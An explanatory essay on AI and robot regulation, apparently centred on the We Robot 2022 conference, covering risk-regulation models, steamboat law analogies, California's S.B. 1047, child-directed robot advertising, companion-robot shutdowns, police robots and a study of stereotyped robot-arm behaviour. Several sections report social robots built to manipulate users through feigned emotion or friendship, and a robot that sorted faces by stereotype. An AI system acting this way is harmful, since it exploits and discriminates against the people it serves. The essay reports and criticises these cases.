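Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation, each with its own history and purpose. The last column shows which of the five AI examples is closest to each model.

| Model | Origin | Purpose | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | American federal agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Measure harms and weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits | None of the five mainly follows it |
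| Democratic oversight | American environmental law | Inform the public about risks before a project starts | Washington State bill |
| Risk-based allocation of enforcement | The UK's Hampton Report of 2005 | Direct inspections and penalties to the riskiest firms or activities | Draft AI Act |
| Enterprise risk management | Companies' internal practice | Make an organisation look for and reduce its own risks continuously | NIST guidance |

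People who support an "impact assessment" may therefore want different things. The Washington bill would have required a public agency to invite comments on its assessment and get approval from a state official, while EU data protection law allows a company to keep its assessment to itself. Supporters of confidentiality argue that staff will be less candid about problems if critics or competitors can read what they write. Campaigners who had environmental law in mind may be disappointed by an internal procedure they will never see.

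As a compromise, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would not have made companies publish their full assessments, but would have required the Federal Trade Commission to issue a yearly report and a public database with selected information. Kaminski remains sceptical that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when nobody outside can check. Public disclosure also has limits. American environmental law makes agencies disclose a project's effects but does not make them choose the less harmful option, and they assess those effects once, before the project begins.

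### What counts as safe

Thomasen (2023) starts from the idea that "safety" sounds more definite than "risk", but lawmakers seldom explain what they mean by it. The article, *Safety in Artificial Intelligence & Robotics Governance in Canada*, is the published version of *Safety Paradoxes*. Thomasen thanks the We Robot 2022 community for its comments, but also cites events from after the conference, so some of the article must be newer than the draft.

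In the narrow sense, safety means preventing a specific harm, such as a collision. The comprehensive sense also includes freedom from surveillance and discrimination, and a community's ability to respond when someone is harmed. Thomasen takes this broader sense largely from writers who want to abolish police and prisons, among them Angela Davis, Ruth Wilson Gilmore and Mariame Kaba. These writers have thought in unusual detail about what keeps people safe, because they have to explain what would replace the police. They also ask who belongs to the "public" in "public safety", a question that can be useful even to readers who don't want to abolish the police.

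Canada's drone rules illustrate the narrow sense. Neither the Aeronautics Act nor the aviation regulations define safety, but the rules on how, when and where people may fly show that it means avoiding crashes, injuries and damage to property. This meaning leaves out privacy harms, such as a drone filming people in their gardens. The transport ministry has published privacy guidelines for drone users, but it cannot enforce them. Although safety in this sense protects the public rather narrowly, it gives the government broad power. Courts have let the minister put aviation safety ahead of individual interests, even when someone loses a job after the minister refuses a security clearance.

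Police invoke safety to justify technology as well as to restrict it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police appealed to public safety when journalists revealed that it had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition system built on illegally collected photographs. The force said it had used the system in three cases, one to identify a suspect abroad and two to protect victims. Thomasen objects that false matches have led to wrongful arrests in the United States, and that even an accurate system would extend police surveillance. Toronto's 2022 policy on police use of AI is nevertheless based on the expectation that AI can increase public safety. In October 2022, a parliamentary committee recommended a temporary, partial moratorium on police use of facial recognition.

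A regulator may not be able to work with the comprehensive sense of safety. An aviation official can set a maximum height for drones, but has neither the power nor the training to protect a community from every kind of harm. An instruction to pursue safety in all its senses could also justify almost any decision, which is the vagueness Thomasen criticises. She replies that no single law has to cover every sense, and that officials should state which part of safety their rule deals with and recognise what it leaves out.

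This demand is practical, because if the government called its drone rules "collision avoidance", people would see that someone else still had to deal with privacy. The broader sense can also lead to a definite decision. In December 2021, Toronto's city council temporarily banned sidewalk robots to assess how they would affect people with limited mobility or vision, older people and children. But Thomasen's reply does not help much when one group's safety conflicts with another's. The police could say that facial recognition protected two victims, while people at risk of a false match could say that it endangered them. Each agency may also leave the remaining harms to the others. The broader sense is more useful for testing officials' claims than as a standard for inspectors, who would face Kaminski's problem of harms that nobody can measure.

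### What steamboats have to do with it

Bhargavi Ganesh, Stuart Anderson and Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh argued that AI is not too new or complex for existing methods of regulation. Their example was the American response to steamboat accidents in the nineteenth century. The paper won a prize, according to *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, a news item from Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures, which Vallor directed. The prize may have been one of several, since the item's text has "a best paper award".

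*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note published in the Washington University Law Review in July 2026, discusses what AI regulators can learn from the Industrial Revolution. It recounts how all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, leaving about 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat act that July. The act told federal judges to appoint inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but it defined neither word. It also barred inspectors from having a financial interest in building steamboats, which excluded most people who understood the machinery.

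In July 1852, the steamboat Henry Clay was wrecked while racing another boat on the Hudson. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Thirty-three days later, Congress passed a second act, which specified boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, and introduced licences for pilots and engineers. But local officials still carried out the inspections, and some were lax or corrupt. In April 1865, the Sultana exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and far too many people on board. More than 1,700 died, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. An act of 1871 created a national inspection service with uniform standards and the power to limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard carries out these inspections today.

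Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor saw this as a constructive response by a government with few resources. In the Centre for Technomoral Futures' summary of their view, regulation takes trial and error and must change with the technology. They saw a case for independent government auditors of AI and possibly for licences. They also valued differences between countries. Britain learned from the American steamboat laws, and the United States took engineering standards and penalties for inspectors from Britain and France.

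*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* instead lists the steamboat acts among regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harm. It criticises the 1838 act's vague wording and the lack of central oversight until 1871. But it accepts that the 1852 act made steamboats safer, and concedes in a footnote that even the 1838 act may have succeeded, since its title promised only "better security" for passengers' lives. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to judge each law separately or the process as a whole. A list of disasters can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many people would have died without the laws.

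The critics have a good point about AI, though. If the lesson of the steamboat acts is to write precise standards and enforce them centrally, lawmakers today have less excuse for taking another thirty-three years to learn it. But standards can also be too precise. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the rule later applied to light motor cars too.

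The James Madison Institute (2026), a think tank in Florida, uses steamboats and railways to argue for the opposite policy of deploying a technology first and regulating proven harms afterwards. It admits that people were hurt in the process.

The steamboat analogy is also limited because some harms from AI are harder to notice. Everyone could see that a boiler had exploded, and engineers could look for the cause, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program was involved. Steamboat regulation is therefore good evidence that governments can regulate a complicated new machine, but weaker evidence that they can deal with such harms, which worry Kaminski and Thomasen.

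### How the rules get made

In American administrative law, an agency must normally invite public comment before it issues a binding rule, but usually not before it issues guidance, which explains how it reads the law or plans to act. Henderson and Krass's *Algorithmic Rulemaking vs. Algorithmic Guidance* applied this distinction to algorithms. Suppose a benefits agency buys a program that scores applications for signs of fraud. If staff must reject every application above a certain score, the cutoff works like a binding rule issued without public comment. If staff may ignore the score, it is closer to guidance, although staff who trust the program too much may follow it anyway. Public comment could also expose the kind of hidden policy choice that Wagner describes.

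Hinkle's *Tales from the Sausage Factory*, on state robot legislation, takes its title from the joke that nobody should watch laws or sausages being made. Hinkle works for the trial lawyers' association, which has an interest in keeping injured people able to sue.

California's S.B. 1047, a later state bill, changed considerably as it moved through the legislature. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the risk of catastrophic harm. An early version covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies and trade associations protested. The final version covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, powerful models would have fallen below the cost threshold, which the responsible agency had no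 authority to lower.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which used about 3% of that number of operations and reportedly cost $6.3 million. It still scored higher on one benchmark than leading models from a few months earlier. Legislators had chosen quantities that were easy to count but poor indicators of what a model could do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

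### What became of the proposals

The final EU AI Act still sorts systems by risk, from prohibited uses down to minimal risk, and so keeps the British model. Kaminski had criticised the draft for giving no rights to the people affected. The final Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but no compensation scheme. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, written in mid-2026, describes the Commission's proposed delays as part of a wider softening of the Act.

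Neither the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 nor the Washington State bill passed, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in mid-2026. Some states had passed their own laws. Colorado, for example, had one against discrimination, and California had one on transparency for the most advanced models. The Justice Department had set up a task force to challenge such state laws. NIST's guidance remained voluntary, but federal agencies must manage the risks of their own "high-impact" systems and stop using any whose risks they cannot reduce. This requirement partly answers Kaminski's first objection, because it allows for the possibility that an agency should not use a system at all.

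Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act covered psychological harm and discrimination as well as physical injury, but Thomasen noted that it left many details to later regulations. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In June 2026, the government published "AI for All", a strategy that combines plans for targeted laws with public investment and voluntary codes. Federal departments must already complete an impact assessment for automated decisions about individuals and give those people notice and reasons. The strategy places no equivalent duty on private companies, and Just Security found that it named no authority to supervise them.

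## What robots do to the people around them

Robots can also affect people in ways that a risk assessment can't easily measure. For example, a child can become fond of a robot, or nursing home residents can lose one they had grown used to. Several of the 2022 papers dealt with such effects, and workshop participants were asked to write rules for them.

### Selling through friendship

Social robots are machines designed to interact personally with people through speech, eye contact and gestures. DiPaola and Darling's draft *LuLaRobot* was about using these robots as salespeople. The title probably alludes to LuLaRoe, an American company whose sellers market clothes to their own friends. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo (2023) summarize the draft as arguing that social robots can be uniquely manipulative because they combine social persuasion with large-scale data collection.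 A robot in the living room can record what a child talks about and use that to bring up a product at the right moment.

People respond socially even to machines that weren't designed to encourage this. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people rated their experience with a computer more favourably when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they used an identical one or pen and paper. Companies can profit from such responses. Sony launched the robot dog AIBO as a toy in the 1990s. A later version costs $2,900 and needs a $300 yearly subscription, so Sony earns more the longer an owner stays attached to it.

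Under American consumer law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision to buy. The FTC judges advertising aimed at children by how an ordinary child would understand it. Suppose a game's maker pays to have a robot tell a girl that it loves the company's new dinosaur game. Hiding the payment is probably deceptive. Having the robot first say that the remark is an advertisement removes that deception, but the girl may still want the game because she sees the robot as a friend and doesn't want to disappoint it.

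Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that looks sad so that its owner will buy a software upgrade. Few adults would believe that the machine is suffering, so it is hard to argue that the sad look misled them. The FTC's ban on unfair practices may fit better than its ban on deceptive ones. It covers substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A regulator would still have to show that many small purchases add up to substantial harm. Hartzog (2015) wanted a "light but steady" response from the FTC, which usually defers to industry standards and avoids abrupt changes.

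A month after the Seattle conference, the FTC held an event called *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2022). According to the transcript, FTC chair Lina Khan said that children watching a television programme used to see the same commercials, which parents could easily monitor, but that social media and targeted advertising had changed this. Parents would find it even harder to supervise a child's chat with a robot.

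### What the children chose

DiPaola also told the audience about a study of children and robot advertising. Grossman's *Insert a human* gives the number of children as 75, but the published study, *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots* (DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues, 2022), had 62 participants aged 9 to 12. The larger number probably comes from *How does my robot know who I am?* (DiPaola, 2021), a master's thesis about 75 pupils who lived with a social robot called Jibo for two months. Some children may have taken part in both studies.

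The advertising study asked the children to design policies for future robots. It grew out of a project that Ostrowski describes in *Robot Policy Design Toolkit* as a way for people of any age to write rules for a robot in their own home. According to Grossman, the children could choose no advertisements, advertisements that the robot had to disclose, or advertisements in casual conversation, and they preferred the last option. Some reasoned that the robot would show that it knew more about them, and that they would have something else to talk about with it.

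Grossman found this disturbing because the children knew the robot's designers had intended it to be a "friend". She concluded that no amount of media literacy would protect people from such relationships. DiPaola said relationship-building in robots "works better if it is more deceptive".

The children chose the kind of advertising they expected to enjoy. Their choice doesn't show whether they would recognise an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, or how often they would ask their parents to buy something. To find that out, researchers would have to let robots advertise to children and record what happened, which raises ethical problems. The result is useful to lawmakers because it shows that a disclosure rule may be unpopular with the people it protects. Hidden advertisements would be no less deceptive if a company could truthfully say that children like them better.

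The thesis gives better evidence on whether education helps. DiPaola divided the pupils into four groups. One had no lessons, one learned how social robots work and affect society, one learned to program Jibo, and one did both. The lessons gave children a clearer idea of what the robot could do, but did not measurably change how close they felt to it or how much they used it. Those who learned about the effects on society trusted their robot significantly less.

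The study averaged fewer than twenty children per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in attachment. The drop in trust may also make children harder to sell to, even if they like the robot. Grossman is therefore more pessimistic than this evidence justifies.

Friendly machines can exploit adults as well as children. The main American law on children's online privacy covers only those under 13, but DiPaola and Calo argue that anyone can become vulnerable in the wrong circumstances, such as an adult who starts drinking after a trauma and grows attached to a chatbot. Among other remedies, they discuss duties of loyalty, which would require a company to put its users' interests first. Such a duty could apply to the company behind the sad vacuum cleaner even if nobody believed the machine was sad.

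### When a robot leaves

Björling and Riek's *Designing for Exit* looked at how such relationships end. A nursing home may rotate a robot out of service, or the family of an autistic child may decide that a therapy robot has done its job. Engineers may regard this as the normal end of a project, but Björling and Riek noted in the draft that people name robots, dress them and hold funerals for them when they stop working. Owners of the first AIBO held funerals after Sony stopped making spare parts.

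In one case from the draft, which The Columbian reported, a nursing home resident with dementia regained the ability to speak because of a robot, then stopped speaking when the robot was gone. A single case can't show how common this is, and dementia can take away speech for other reasons. The robot may also have given staff and visitors something to talk about with the resident, who then lost those conversations too. But if the robot did help, removing it ended a treatment, which a care home would not normally do without a plan.

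The 2022 accounts of the paper describe this problem but not the duties that Björling and Riek proposed for designers. The cases suggest some duties. A care home could decide before the robot arrives how long it will stay, and tell residents. It could later reduce the robot's visits gradually, have a person take over its tasks, and check afterwards whether anyone has got worse.

The chatbot companion Replika provided a test of these ideas a few months after the conference. Users could pay for a premium version that included erotic conversation. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app lacked safeguards for children. Luka apparently responded by removing erotic conversation for everyone. The chatbot suddenly began to reject advances from people who thought of it as a partner. Many were so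 distressed that Luka posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for existing users.

Luka gave no useful warning and did not phase the feature out, so advance planning might have reduced the harm. The case also involved a conflict that a nursing home would not usually face, because a regulator acted to protect children and the company's response hurt adults. An authority that believes a product endangers children can't wait for every user to say goodbye, but it could ask the company how it will treat people who depend on the product.

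Planning is harder when the company closes. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they relied on its servers. It later released software that let technically skilled owners keep their robots running. The essay *What Happens When Robots Die?* argues for end-of-life standards and for open, modular designs that keep robots working after the seller goes out of business. A duty to meet such standards has to apply when the robot is sold, since a bankrupt company has little money to meet it later.

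Designers can also change how a robot shuts down. *It was Tragic* (2025) experimentally compares a standard shutdown with a specially designed one, because people tend to read a robot's movements as signs of its intentions and inner state. A gentle farewell might comfort a child, but it would also use the same social cues that worry DiPaola and Darling, and could strengthen the belief that the machine has feelings.

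### Robot dogs in police work

People can choose whether to buy a companion robot, but not whether they meet a police robot on the street. The subtitle of Kemper and Kolain's *K9 Police Robots* listed three ways to see a four-legged robot: as a strolling drone, a "RoboDog" or a lethal weapon. If the robot is seen as a drone, the main legal issue is what the police may film and store. If it is seen as a police dog, the issues are intimidation and physical force. A weapon needs rules on who may use it and when. A robot can also change category if the police attach an arm or an explosive to it.

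Kolain gave the example of a robot that tells someone drinking vodka in public is forbidden, and the person replies that the bottle contains water. Robots in 2022 could not process that answer or check whether it was true, so Kolain thought it made no sense to use them where social interaction was necessary.

Language models have since made the conversation much easier. The robot still has to find out what is in the bottle, and the person needs someone who can correct a mistake. A police officer could smell the drink or decide it wasn't worth arguing about. A robot that passed the question to a remote officer would have a human in the loop, but that officer might see only a camera image.

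American police already used robots when Kemper and Kolain presented their paper, mostly for dangerous jobs. Seattle's police had robots to examine possible bombs and enter places that might be unsafe for officers. The city council had also approved $120,000 in federal money for two robots with "firing circuits", which set off charges to open a way into a building. New York's police had ended their contract for a robot dog in 2021 after critics compared it to a dystopian surveillance drone.

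Police use of robots then grew. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use potentially lethal, remote-controlled robots in emergencies, according to the University of Michigan (2024). It reversed the decision the following month after public protest. In May 2023 Los Angeles voted 8 to 4 to accept a $278,000 robot dog donated by a police foundation, and required quarterly reports on its use and any problems. New York's police also adopted new robots under Mayor Eric Adams, who called them "the beginning of a series of rollouts", according to *The Future of Law Enforcement*.

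CJTTEC, a consortium that evaluates technology for American law enforcement, describes police robots as a way to reduce risks to officers, bystanders and suspects. This is convincing for bomb disposal, but police can buy a robot for one purpose and use it for another. In 2016 police in Dallas used a bomb disposal robot to kill a gunman with explosives. Criminal Legal News' *Robotic Police Dogs Being Adopted Across Country* reports that Calo was not concerned about that event at the time, and said people would start to worry when robots took part in traffic stops or when police put non-lethal weapons on drones. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, opposes police arming any robot or drone, even with tear gas, because police tend to find new uses for a technology once they have it.

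*Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a draft from the next We Robot, called existing regulation "anemic" and explored whether laws on officers' conduct could apply to robots. Those laws would need adjusting, because they allow an officer to shoot in self-defence and a robot has no life to defend. Its use of force would have to depend on danger to someone else. The police in Dallas justified the killing this way, saying other options would have exposed officers to grave danger.

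### Ethics as a cultural practice

The effects of rules for police or companies also depend on how people use them at work. Sloane's *Understanding AI Ethics as Cultural Practice* treated ethics as an activity with its own customs. A related paper by Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022), *German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"*, explains the approach. Most discussion of AI ethics produces principles or technical definitions of concepts such as fairness. Less of it is about how the people who build AI understand ethics and organise themselves to act on it.

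Suppose a start-up promises on its website to avoid discrimination, and an engineer finds a problem two days before a product launch. Whether the company delays the launch may depend on who speaks at meetings, what investors expect and what happened to the last person who objected. An outsider who read only the website wouldn't know about any of this. Even with a description of the company's habits, regulators would still need a standard for judging whether those habits are good.

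In its documentation for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, OpenAI declared any deployed use out of scope. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) found several robotics papers that used CLIP anyway. The researchers behind them did not routinely check for such warnings. Only one of the papers included similar documentation of its own and mentioned possible bias, in an appendix.

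### Sorting people by their faces

Hundt and three of the study's four other authors were on the Seattle speaker list, so they probably presented it there. The study had come out that June.

The study tested a robot arm in a simulation. Each trial started with two blocks, each showing a photograph of a different person's face. The robot received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box" and could make up to three moves. The photographs came from a database of 597 people who had described their own race and sex. Hundt and colleagues ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands, whose terms included jobs, religions, insults and words such as "criminal".

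A face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the robot should have refused nearly all the commands. Instead, it put blocks with men's faces in the box in about 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. The four largest gaps were between Black women and men of each racial group. The robot chose Black women 11.7 percentage points less often than Asian men and 8.8 points less often than Black men.

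Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference between groups as a "malignant stereotype", and in 1.3 million trials even a tiny difference can be significant. The largest gaps are not tiny, but these averages cover all commands and so mix different harms, since being overlooked as a doctor is a disadvantage but being overlooked as a criminal is an advantage. The averages mainly show that the system treated faces unequally. The results for single commands are needed to show which stereotype it followed.

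The study covered one robot method and used American racial categories, and its database had no category for non-binary people. It does not measure the robots of 2026, but the harm it describes could be quite ordinary. If a warehouse robot handled packages with a Black woman's face on them less reliably, the warehouse might charge the seller extra for manual handling. Hundt and colleagues pointed out that a robot that didn't move at all would do better on the commands it should refuse. They recommended pausing, reworking or even winding down such methods until researchers can show that they are safe and just.

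### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

The workshops on 14 September showed how hard it is to turn such concerns into instructions. One group had to redesign delivery robots for an imaginary city about the size of Seattle. In the scenario, injuries to pedestrians had risen, residents of a retirement community could no longer take their daily walks in peace, and one company's robot passed a restaurant while playing advertisements for the restaurant's competitor.

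The participants suggested banning the advertisements, limiting robots to walking speed, and requiring lights and sounds. Even "walking speed" needs an exact number before a programmer can use it. Many of the other ideas had little to do with the robot. According to Grossman's *Coding ethics*, people wanted to turn road space into zones for pedestrians and robots, or to send packages through the sewers, which the city would have had to approve and pay for.

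In a later exercise led by Cindy Grimm, Ruth West and Thomasen, Grossman's group planned a small robot made of 3D-printed engineered wood. Grimm pointed out that the sensors they wanted would not all fit on it and would drain the battery.

### Beer for the baby

The household exercise came from Paige Tutosi's winning entry in a robot ethics competition. Participants received short lists of rooms, people and objects, and had to write rules for a robot servant that carries things to people. In a sample set of rules, nobody could send beer to the baby or chocolate to the dog.

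Some groups listed what was forbidden and others listed what was permitted. A smaller version of the problem shows the difference. If a robot can carry beer, chocolate, water, pills or a ball to a household's mother, grandfather, baby or dog, there are twenty possible deliveries.

| | List of forbidden deliveries | List of permitted deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | No beer for the baby, no chocolate for the dog | Water for everyone, beer and chocolate for the adults, the ball for the baby and the dog |
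| Deliveries allowed | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| What the author forgot | Pills for the baby | Pills for the grandfather |
| Result | The robot delivers them | The robot refuses |
| Someone buys bleach | Anyone can have it, including the baby | Nobody can have it until someone adds a rule |

Grossman compares the first method to English or American law and the second to German law. The comparison is loose, because German law also generally lets people do what it doesn't forbid. She writes that the English method requires people to foresee everything that could go wrong, but she also calls it easier to code and safer for manufacturers, with robots limited to what is "known-safe". That limit belongs to the German method. A robot with a list of forbidden deliveries will make any delivery that the list's writers failed to foresee.

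Both lists are easy to code, since the program only has to look up a delivery and apply a default if it isn't listed. A forbidden list starts out shorter, but nobody can be sure it is complete. A permitted list takes more work and makes the robot less useful, but it usually protects the manufacturer better when something unexpected happens. It can still lead to harm, for example if the robot won't bring a grandfather his pills. A household could combine the two by permitting ordinary deliveries and having the robot ask an adult about everything else.

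Neither method determines which adult that should be. Grossman's group wondered whether the mother was in charge of the robot, or had dementia and lived with a daughter who controlled it. Then someone asked who was paying for the robot. A government that provided robots to people on benefits could decide what the robots were allowed to fetch, much as some governments restrict what people can buy with prepaid benefit cards.

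### Bad rules and unnecessary robots

Hartzog introduced the "Bad Ideas Lounge", where participants brought terrible rules for robots and then designed machines to obey them. Bayes and Jenkins report that the designs included sidewalk robots that yelled at people to get out of the way, and "slothbots" that moved extremely slowly for safety and had fur so that people would feel empathy. One team proposed that all robots be made of human skin.

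The jokes resemble some of the serious proposals. A shouting robot would comply with a rule requiring robots to warn pedestrians by sound. A slothbot would injure few people but would block the sidewalk for longer, which was the retirement community's complaint. Bayes and Jenkins concluded from the session that well-meant rules can have unforeseen results. They worked for a robot company, which had an interest in that conclusion, but the examples support it.

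Some participants doubted that the robots were necessary. Grossman's group could think of no advantage of delivery robots over existing services, except for companies that wanted to cut labour costs, and worried that the public would lose control of its sidewalks. During the paper sessions, a commentator made a similar point about police drones that guard a pipeline built through a community without its consent, saying that the pipeline could go somewhere else or the country could move to renewable energy instead of building it.

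This objection goes further than Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation, because it concerns what problem the robot solves and for whom. It is weaker for some robots. In Ukraine, for example, Spot robots could drag unexploded cluster bombs to disposal pits, a job that would otherwise put a person at risk.
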